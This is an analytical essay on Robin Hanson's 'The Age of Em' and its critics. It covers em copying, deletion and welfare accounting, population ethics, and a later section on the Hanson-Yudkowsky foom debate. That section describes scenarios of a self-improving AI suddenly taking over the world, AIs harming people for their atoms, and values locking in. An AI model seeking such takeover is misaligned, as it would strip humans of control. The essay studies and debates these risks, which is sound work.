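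Employers would have reasons to end long-lived copies as well as spurs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner can immediately replace a deleted mind with a fully trained newer one, so economic pressure could favor erasing minds as soon as they become obsolete. A recession might also kill ems, as bad harvests killed poor farmers. Ending long-lived copies would be harder to defend than ending spurs, because the copies would have had years to build separate lives. Owners could keep the files, but a stored em that nobody will ever pay to run is hardly better off than a deleted one.

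Slow retirement would avoid the problem at little cost, but it might not give the retirees much. Suppose an em makes 720,000 spurs during its career and retires them all at a millionth of human speed. By Hanson's estimates, running them would cost less than a thousandth as much as running one typical em. But if the em era lasts two calendar years, even a spur that retires at the start would experience only about a minute before the era ends.

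### Fear and loss

In an online exchange with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Hanson said that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death if one uses the word broadly enough. He added that this doesn't mean individuals will often feel terror, which depends much more on psychology and on how they think about their situation. Armstrong answered that he didn't want a future of "death-filled worlds".

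Hanson has a good answer to the worry that ems would be terrified of ending, which would be a harm in itself even if the ending were harmless. If ems are calm about ending, their last minutes go better. But we can't infer from their calm how much they lose, because someone who dies unexpectedly in their sleep feels no fear and may still lose a great deal.

Estimates of that loss vary greatly with how one counts. An em that lives for a subjective century dies once, while the same amount of experience divided among hour-long spurs involves about 876,000 endings. If every ending is equally bad, the spurs' endings are about 876,000 times as bad in total. If an ending is bad in proportion to the experience that nobody will remember afterward, the two losses are equal, because each destroys a century of memories. The second way of counting fits how people react to the sleeping pill, but it seems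 to understate how bad the ending is for a year-old copy with a family.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a third possibility, that death is bad because of the life it prevents. A spur has an adult mind and could live for a very long time, so it might lose far more than an hour. They suggest that such minds could have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. But when hardware is scarce, giving one spur an extra hour takes an hour from another. Longer lives would mean fewer endings, and might be fairer if other ems live for centuries, but they wouldn't increase the total amount of experience. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person, who can die young, or another instance of the same person, who doesn't die when the copy ends.

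### The remembered holiday

An employer could also make ems remember far more leisure than they collectively have. Alexander's *Book review* gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day. The employer lets the surgeon have one good night's sleep and saves a copy. Whenever the working copy gets tired, the employer deletes that copy after the current operation and starts again from the rested one. The same method works for vacations.

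Suppose an em takes a week off and its employer then makes a thousand copies, each of which works for one day and ends. Each copy remembers its last eight days as seven of leisure and one of work. But the holiday happened only once, so the ems lived through seven days of leisure and a thousand days of work in total, and leisure made up about 0.7% of that time.

Suppose each day of the seven-day holiday is worth 10 points to the em who has it, and a day's work is slightly unpleasant, at −1, for each of the 1,000 copies. Each copy remembers an average of (7 × 10 − 1) / 8, or about 8.6 points a day, and might sincerely say that its life had been wonderful. But the holiday happened only once, so the total is 70 − 1,000, or −930. If a day's work is worth +1 instead, the total becomes +1,070, but the remembered average rises only to about 8.9. The total therefore depends almost entirely on whether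 the work is pleasant, which hardly affects the copies' opinions of their lives.

Researchers who study happiness today can ask people to rate their lives as a whole, or ask them at random moments how they feel. Most people actually had the holidays they remember, and had each one only once, so the two methods can't give different results in quite this way. Hanson's claim that most ems find it good to be an em is closer to the first method, since he points to their memories of recent leisure and a long history of success. The claim may be true, but those memories don't show that ems feel good while they work. To show that, Hanson needs his separate claim that ems love their jobs.

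Remembering leisure can still make work more pleasant. If an em is copied a thousand times just after a holiday, each copy may be cheerful all day, so the cheerfulness counts a thousand times while the holiday counts only once.

Whether a copy has had a holiday also depends on one's view of copies. If a copy is a continuation of the em who took the week off, it can claim the holiday as part of its own past, as Parfit's replica can claim the original's past. If it is a new person, its whole life is one day of work, and its memories of the holiday are someone else's. A defender of the em world can't treat spurs as brief parts of longer lives when they end and then count each one as a separate person who has had a holiday.

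Poverty by itself may matter less than how the work feels. People in poor countries tend to rate their lives lower than people in rich ones, but hunger and illness probably explain part of the gap, and ems would have neither. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one participant cited positive psychology for the view that people need comfort or luxury less than they need something to be enthusiastic about. An em on a very low wage could have that if it is absorbed in its work, but not if it only remembers being absorbed in something last week.

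### Wanting to go on

Asking ems whether they want to live may not settle whether their lives are worth living. Hanson predicted in 1994 that uploads with evolved values would mostly value life "even when life is hard or short". If ems would want to live under almost any conditions, we can learn little about their conditions from the fact that they want to live.

Wanting to continue a life also differs from thinking it was worth starting. During the exchange, someone asked why Armstrong seemed to consider his own life worth living. A middle-aged translator answered that he was still alive, but wasn't sure this was enough evidence. The translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and wasn't ready to die, but would ask why on earth anyone would want to create another person to live the same 56 years. Another participant knew several people who didn't think their own lives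 were worth living but stayed alive to improve the world.

A spur could easily be in that position. It wakes up with its original's loyalties and may want to finish a job for its team even if the hour is miserable. It would be better to ask whether the spur would skip the hour if the work could get done just as well without anyone experiencing it. If it would, it may still have good reasons to exist, but they mostly concern other people.

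### Better lives or more of them

Hanson said Armstrong seemed to think that the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living, and would prefer that they had never existed. He suggested that Armstrong most wanted people very much like himself to remain dominant. Armstrong replied that he would rather they had lived better lives than been more numerous. He wanted a future with more excitement, freedom and fun. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him, to avoid the Malthusian future.

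This answers the charge of favoring his own kind, but not the question about the past. One participant thought a moral theory doesn't have to say whether past lives should have happened, as long as it is consistent about future choices. That is reasonable as a guide to action, but it doesn't explain why a hard life in the future would be worse than an equally hard one in the past.

When a participant pressed Hanson to compare the em world with life now, he said this wasn't a realistic choice, because people can make only minor adjustments to what happens. As a comparison, though, he wrote that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway "sounds good."

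We can compare their positions by giving each life an invented welfare score, where a score of zero means the life is no better or worse than never existing.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 10 | 100 billion | 10 |
| The same humans plus 1 trillion ems at 1 | 1.1 trillion | about 1.09 |
| The same humans plus 1 trillion ems at 9 | 9.1 trillion | about 9.01 |
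| 1 trillion ems at 1 and no humans | 1 trillion | 1 |

On the total view, a world is better when the sum of everyone's welfare is higher, so adding the ems is a great improvement even if each of them scores only 1. On the average view, adding them is a disaster, even though no human loses anything and every em is glad to exist. A worse problem for the average view is that if everyone alive were being tortured, adding people whose torture was slightly milder would count as an improvement, because it would raise the average.

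Hanson's remarks mostly fit the total view, on which a world with more good lives in it contains more good. When a participant in *Superintelligence 18* hoped for universal abundance, Hanson answered that this would require strict limits on population growth, and so would mean the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet exist. People who never exist aren't poor, but the total view doesn't depend on the claim that they are.

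The total view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. With the scores above, 10 billion lives at 10 are worse than any number above 100 billion at 1, or above 10 trillion at 0.01. An em world of a trillion lives at 1 looks like a real example of such a larger population. Many people think a view that implies the Repugnant Conclusion must be wrong.

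But Hanson doesn't claim that em lives are barely worth living. Given the comfort and enjoyable work he predicts, he would presumably place them much closer to the table's third row than to its second. A subsistence wage barely covers the cost of running an em, but an em that earns no more than that can still enjoy its life very much.

Competition would push wages down to the point where life is barely worth living only if ems' own reluctance to make copies set the wage. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and ems refuse to make copies for less than $2, because they think a copy earning less would not have a life worth living. Competition then pushes the wage down to $2, and the last em to accept has a life that it considers barely worth living. If enough ems would happily live on 50 cents, the cost of hardware sets the wage at $1, and those ems are comfortably above their own minimum. Hanson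 forecasts the second case. His critics could still say that selection had lowered the ems' minimum without making their lives any better.

Counting heads also understates how much the total view favors ems. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the well-being a fast mind gains from longer life should be measured in subjective time, not calendar time. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed for two calendar years would have 2 quadrillion subjective years of experience. If each of those years is worth 1 point of well-being, 10 billion humans at 10 points a year each would need 20,000 calendar years to match the ems' total.

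Hanson's comparison adds ems to an unchanged human population, but someone who cares only about total welfare might have a reason to keep moving resources from humans to ems. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If a digital mind's life scores 1 and a human's scores 10, the energy produces twelve times as much welfare when it goes to the digital minds.

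Someone who cares only about the total may still prefer fewer ems with better lives. Suppose the same hardware could support either a trillion ems who each score 1 or half as many who work shorter hours and score 3. The smaller population has the higher total, 1.5 trillion, so in this case Hanson's way of counting supports Armstrong's preference for better lives. But if the trillion ems already score 9, halving their number raises the total only if the rest score above 18, nearly twice the score of the humans in the example.

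## What the reviews show about the foom disagreement

Hanson's best-known dispute about the future began in late 2008, before *The Age of Em*, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about foom, a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI. They debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A 2013 e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects the posts. Most of the argument was about how AI would develop, but some concerned whether people should mind if their descendants come to have different values. The reviews of *The Age of Em* help separate these two subjects, because no single AI takes over the em world.

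### One winner or many competitors

Yudkowsky's case for foom begins with an AI that is good at designing AI. It improves itself, and the improved version is better at finding further improvements. How far this goes depends on how much each gain helps with the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI first makes itself 10% more capable. If each gain leads to another half as large (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the total improvement is about 20%. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the AI keeps improving until it reaches the limits of its hardware.

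In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would begin runaway improvement by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI. A commenter objected that a program that makes other programs faster can also speed itself up, but only to a limited extent. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point himself, but he thought an AI that could improve every part of its own design would be different.

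The two men also disagreed about where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky thought it came mostly from architecture, the basic design of a mind, which depends on a few deep insights. A small team could find these insights and would need little from anyone else. Hanson thought that minds and economies are capable mainly because of a huge stock of small innovations that many people built up over a long time. No team could quickly reproduce that stock alone, so he expected progress to be gradual and widely shared.

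Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if foom took two years rather than a weekend, and two years is about as long as the whole em era. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Ordinary humans could lose their central place about as quickly in Hanson's future as in a slow foom. The main difference is that in a foom one AI outgrows everyone else, while in the em world trillions of ems compete and none gets far ahead.

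### An act of war

Values came up openly near the end of the 2008 debate, when Hanson wrote a post, which already mentions ems, comparing what he and Yudkowsky expected the future to inherit from the past. He argued that human minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industry contain innovations built up through competition, and that these innovations carry values as well as skills. He expected values to keep changing as people added more innovations.

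Hanson described Yudkowsky's alternative as a story in which a team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and forever loves whatever they told it to love. If they choose badly in this story, the universe becomes a horror. Hanson called his own view a "dry account" of individuals shaped by impersonal competition, and Yudkowsky's a "grand inspiring saga".

Yudkowsky thought this misrepresented him. He feared value drift too, but inside a single machine. He expected careless researchers to build an AI that changes itself haphazardly, so that its values wander. Eventually it would become smart enough to protect its values from further change, and whatever values it had by then would stay fixed forever.

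Yudkowsky wanted to prevent this with an AI whose values would survive a billion changes to its own code. Rather than have the programmers choose those values, he wanted the AI to work out what people would value if they thought everything through, combine the results for the whole human species, and rewrite itself to follow whatever had the most coherent support. He personally imagined a superintelligence that set up better rules for the world and then faded into the background, though he didn't think he had any right to program that in.

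Hanson replied in the comments that even a preference this abstract was Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as "an act of war against them." Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who grabs all of it.

That is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to impose his own tastes, but it leaves the problem of consent, because the person dividing the pie still hasn't asked permission to divide it. Hanson's future has a similar problem, although nobody in particular would be deciding for everyone else. People would create ems without asking everyone alive, and those who objected couldn't opt out of a world that ems dominated.

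### Judging a world without foom

The em world should reassure a critic of Hanson who fears only foom, because no single mind takes it over and ems start out with human values. Alexander accepts most of the forecast but still condemns the result, so he and Hanson must disagree about something besides foom. At least part of that disagreement is about how far a future can depart from present values and still be worth wanting.

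Alexander had separated the two fears himself. In an essay that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Alexander agrees that the present is a dreamtime in which art, science, philosophy and love can flourish, but he expects competition to erode them. He writes that people won't be able to coordinate well enough to protect them, even if nothing "much more powerful than all of us combined" appears and stops them.

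Caplan also rejects Hanson's values without believing in foom. In March 2016, he answered a list of claims from Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice and that an AI with no hatred of people might still kill them for their atoms. But he saw no reason to expect AI to become vastly more capable in a short time, and he thought Hanson had won the foom debate. He wrote that governments might build nasty AIs on purpose, but that this scared him no more than nasty governments already do. A bigger role for AI made him slightly less worried, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

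One commenter objected that if almost any goal gives an AI a reason to harm people, someone could build a dangerous AI by accident, without a malicious government. Caplan's calm therefore depends mostly on his forecast that AI won't become powerful quickly. In an Econlib post about the debate e-book, he doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but thought that if it did, it would come gradually and in many places.

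The table places the four men by what they expect and by how they judge a future that competition shapes.

| | Mostly accepts such a future | Mostly rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Expects one AI to take over suddenly | None of the four | Yudkowsky; Alexander (forecast uncertain) |
| Expects broad, gradual change | Hanson | Caplan (attitude to value drift uncertain) |

Alexander's row is uncertain because he defends foom as a serious possibility in his review but doesn't say how likely he thinks it is. Caplan's column is uncertain because he objects to ems replacing conscious people, and he might accept great changes in the values of biological humans. Yudkowsky's position comes from the 2008 debate, since he wrote none of the em reviews.

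Four people are too few to show how attitudes and forecasts are related in general. Without Caplan, the table would fit the theory that the two always go together. He sides with Hanson on foom but rejects Hanson's values, mostly because he doubts that ems feel anything, which has little to do with value drift.

### What else could explain the split

Alexander and Caplan both expect competition to make ems less human than Hanson predicts, so part of their disagreement with him is a factual one about minds. Only objections to ems as Hanson describes them avoid this factual dispute. Alexander makes some, but his harshest criticism is of ems that employers have altered much further.

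The speed of the em era could also matter. Someone who condemns the em world might accept all the same changes if they took ten thousand calendar years.

The reviewers are also an unusual group. Several had read Hanson's blog for years, and people with no interest in value drift were unlikely to write thousands of words about ems. Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) reports a poll of a larger, though hardly representative, group, his 77,000 Twitter followers. Most of those who answered chose a foom-like event as their main fear about AI. A reader replied that the most popular answer probably also covered slower disasters. Even so, the poll makes it hard to argue that people who talk about foom are really worried about value drift.

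How much the attitude matters depends on how likely foom is. Hanson scored the em future at 5 on the scale Caplan gave him. Suppose, for example, that a critic scores it at 1 and that foom leads to a future worth 0.

| Chance of foom | Expected score if the competitive future is worth 5 | Expected score if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When the chance of foom is 1%, the two people differ almost entirely because of how they judge competition. The critic also has less to lose from foom, because he already rates the alternative poorly. He could gain a great deal if someone took control of the future and used it well, while a person who scores competition at 5 has more reason to see the same attempt as a threat. So two people could disagree about Yudkowsky's project even if they agreed on every forecast.

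### Comic books and uneven standards

Attitudes might also influence what people forecast. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that foom "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds an AI that invents super-weapons in a hidden laboratory. Alexander quotes the passage in his *Book review* and says he was a little offended that Hanson treated no other idea so dismissively. He points out that, without the villains, Google or a university just builds an AI smart enough to rewrite its own code, and its intelligence then grows very quickly. He thinks this is no stranger than civilization passing from humans to ems in a year or two.

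Alexander also thinks Hanson judges evidence about AI more strictly than evidence about ems. Surveys of AI researchers generally predicted human-level AI in under 50 years. Hanson instead relied on informal conversations with experts, who told him that their fields had come about 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years, though Alexander gives Hanson's figure as at least 400. For his estimate that ems are about a century away, Hanson was content to cite a few enthusiastic futurists, and as far as Alexander could tell, he hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

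Hanson argued that extra funding for research, including AI research, usually produces much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander found that the study Hanson cited was about how government spending on agricultural research affected crops. He also noted that engineers have usually built new machines without copying biology. For example, cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' airplane didn't flap its wings.

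Alexander was right about which technology would come first, and his complaint about standards of evidence seems fair. But that complaint is mostly about when AI would arrive, not how suddenly. Someone could expect AI within ten years and still think that many companies would develop it together. Only the comic-book remark is about foom itself, and ridicule is poor evidence of why Hanson was skeptical.

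Hanson gives better reasons in the 2023 essay, where he puts the chance of foom at much less than 1% because the scenario combines several things that are rare separately. A very large advance has to come all at once, improve many different abilities, and stay secret within one project for a long time. If each of these had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a method that improved almost everything would be unusually valuable to keep secret, so the three may occur together more often than that.

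Hanson adds that the AI would have to become an agent with its own goals, and that those goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing. A reader objected that the goals wouldn't have to change, since they could be wrong from the start.

Hanson has also said, according to AI Impacts, that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would affect his view of intelligence. If a small change in design had made humans so much more capable, a small team might manage something similar with AI. Someone who doubted foom only because he was comfortable with competition would have little reason to name evidence that might change his mind.

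People's forecasts could also shape their attitudes. Hanson doubts that anyone could control how values change over the long run, and people often accept what they think they can't prevent. Someone who thinks a well-designed AI could steer the future has more reason to be upset when nobody tries.

### Value totalitarians

After the 2008 debate, Hanson came to treat fear of AI as one case of a more general fear of descendants. He explained this in a response to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had argued that a superhuman AI might destroy what people value unless its makers gave it the right goals. In the response, reprinted in the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson replaces "machines" with "descendants" in one of their passages to show that it would read much the same.

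He argues that human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. People therefore see more change in a lifetime of the same length, and are more likely to live alongside younger and stronger generations whose values they dislike. At the growth rates in *The Age of Em*, a farmer who lived 70 years would see less than a tenth of a doubling of the economy, and someone in the industrial era would see nearly five doublings. A biological human would see about 24 in two years of the em era, but a typical em would see only about one in a century of its own experience, so most of this conflict would be between humans and ems.

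Hanson calls people "value totalitarians" if they want a central power to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that affects those values. He compares them to political totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to keep control. He doubts that their plan is feasible, because either every team building AI would have to agree on good values, or the first to succeed would have to choose well and then stop all the others. Still, he concedes that the idea "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

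The person who reposted the text answered that calling something a descendant doesn't make it like a child. People could call a computer virus their child and still not owe it a free choice of values. Whoever builds an AI has to give it some design, and choosing a friendly one is no more brainwashing than choosing an unfriendly one. A commenter added that Hanson's criticism would make sense if people wanted heavy-handed control over ems, but that ems start with human values and other AIs may not.

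A person could have no fear of em values and still fear an AI whose values had never been close to human ones. This is a good reason to keep fear of AI separate from fear of ems, and it also limits what anyone can learn from the reviews.

In a 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson argues that natural selection favors instincts that help descendants, even very different ones. He compares people who fear AI to people on Earth who forbid anyone to leave because settlers in space might one day outnumber them. Before anyone has left, he says, the future settlers and the future people of Earth are equally descendants of people on Earth, so evolution gives no general reason to favor either group. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. In the case of ems, that exception covers nearly everyone, because so few people would found clans. People who don't care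 what natural selection favors also have no reason to accept the argument.

### Grace and Mowshowitz

Hanson explained his position at more length in 2023, in recorded conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases both conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace said it would be bad if most of the future went to minds that produced nothing she considered good. Her example was a process with no experiences that just makes a number go up.

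Hanson answered that people don't know which of their own values are fundamental. Someone may want money in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make money. He asked Grace whether she would be horrified by herself if she found out that a wish for status explained most of what she did. She replied that it would still matter whether anyone was enjoying the experience. Hanson suggested that customers might pay about 5% more for AI assistants that feel something, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace thought customers might prefer assistants that felt nothing.

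Hanson also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A person may not mind if a song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music. They may even accept the end of music if people still enjoy something equally complex and expressive. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace said that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Her answer seems right, because people can recognize some futures as well beyond the limit even if they are unsure exactly where it is.

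When Grace pressed him for his own view, Hanson said he feared that humanity would become a "quiet" civilization, one that controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the solar system and then slowly decays. He would rather have a "loud" one that spreads across a million galaxies, even if its members seem very weird to people today. He thought delaying to gain more control over future values was unlikely to make much difference in the long run.

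If the loud future would last a billion years, though, waiting a thousand years to think would use up only a millionth of it, a small loss if the delay made a better future even slightly more likely. Hanson replies that people often learn little about new things until they try them, and that a power strong enough to stop everyone for a thousand years might never give up control.

Mowshowitz is harder to place in the table. He said he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, but he thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value. He accepts wide variation within the human range but fears what lies outside it. Hanson expects AIs to stay roughly within that range because people will build them to fit human roles. When Grace raised the standard example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, Hanson called it a cartoonish extreme that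 no evolutionary process would favor. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what AIs will be like, just as much of the disagreement over ems is about what ems will be like.

### Carlsmith's critique

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the economy to AIs with humanlike values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the real power. But he takes seriously Hanson's claim that human values would drift very far even without AI.

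Carlsmith says that if this is true, and the people of the distant future would create a world with no value by present standards, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it. Hanson's premise therefore supports the policy he dislikes, at least for people who think control is possible.

Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values in advance. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad of whatever gave them their values, including people who loved suffering. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after careful thought, would be glad they hadn't fixed later generations' values. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition.

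Hanson can't easily use this defense, because he thinks changing conditions have altered values far more than persuasion has. If the Greeks would still have been horrified after careful thought, their example gives people today no reason to accept a future that would horrify them in the same way.

Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that people would endorse after reflection, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should fix present values forever. He shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds, but he rejects the comparison with brainwashing in cases where nobody exists yet. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, hasn't done anything to Sally's mind. He adds that training an AI that already exists raises more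 serious worries about brainwashing.

### Drift that survives competition

Hanson doesn't welcome every change in values. The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* reports that at the 2024 Manifest conference he said he was "scared" of cultural drift and expected "hell to pay" for it. By cultural drift he means changes in culture that competition no longer corrects.

In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points that must stay inside a moving region where cultures can survive. The cloud is more likely to stay there if it has many points, they don't wander much, the region moves slowly, and points outside it die off quickly. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and one that adopted harmful customs could easily disappear. Nations later merged them into one or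 two hundred cultures, and Hanson thinks elites everywhere now share much the same culture. There is also less war and famine to remove cultures with harmful customs, and technology changes conditions much faster.

His main evidence is falling birth rates. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he predicts that population will start to fall and innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and that the descendants of insular groups with many children will eventually take over. In the podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, subtitled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", Daniel Faggella similarly describes him as expecting the current world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it.

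Ems or other AIs might prevent this. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson writes that they could solve the population problem if they fully replaced human workers, but he asks whether they would also stop culture from drifting. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people seem more willing to let capitalism control AIs than to let it control more of human life. But he worries that people might prevent that control by loving AIs too much and giving them many of the protections humans have.

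That worry is disturbing to anyone who thinks ems or AIs can suffer, because such protections might be what keeps their lives worth living. Hanson could reply that a collapsed civilization can't protect anyone, but this doesn't show that every protection makes collapse more likely.

These later writings fit the em book well. Hanson is calm about ems becoming more devoted to work and less troubled by ending, because he expects those changes to help them compete. But it frightens him that rich people have few children, because this makes their culture less likely to last. He seems to prefer changes that survive competition, so it is misleading to call him tolerant of value drift in general.

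He is even willing to steer values. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes markets that estimate how well particular groups will do in the future, with rewards for leaders who raise the estimates. He also says people need to change their values to care more about adapting. Many groups could still live differently, and no central power would have to approve their values, so this isn't what he meant by value totalitarianism. But he wants people to adopt a goal most of them don't have now, and he admits they would be hard to persuade. He has also written that he wants to allow a lot of change while saving some cherished parts of today's culture.

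Yudkowsky isn't against all change either. He would accept new values, however strange they look now, if people would endorse them after careful thought. Suppose a small, peaceful society thinks for centuries and then freely decides to have few children and never leave the solar system. Yudkowsky could accept that choice, but Hanson would see it as the quiet decline he fears most. Suppose instead that ems gradually lose interest in everything except work, and nobody asks whether this is good. If they prosper and spread, they pass Hanson's test, but they pass Yudkowsky's only if people would have approved after careful thought.
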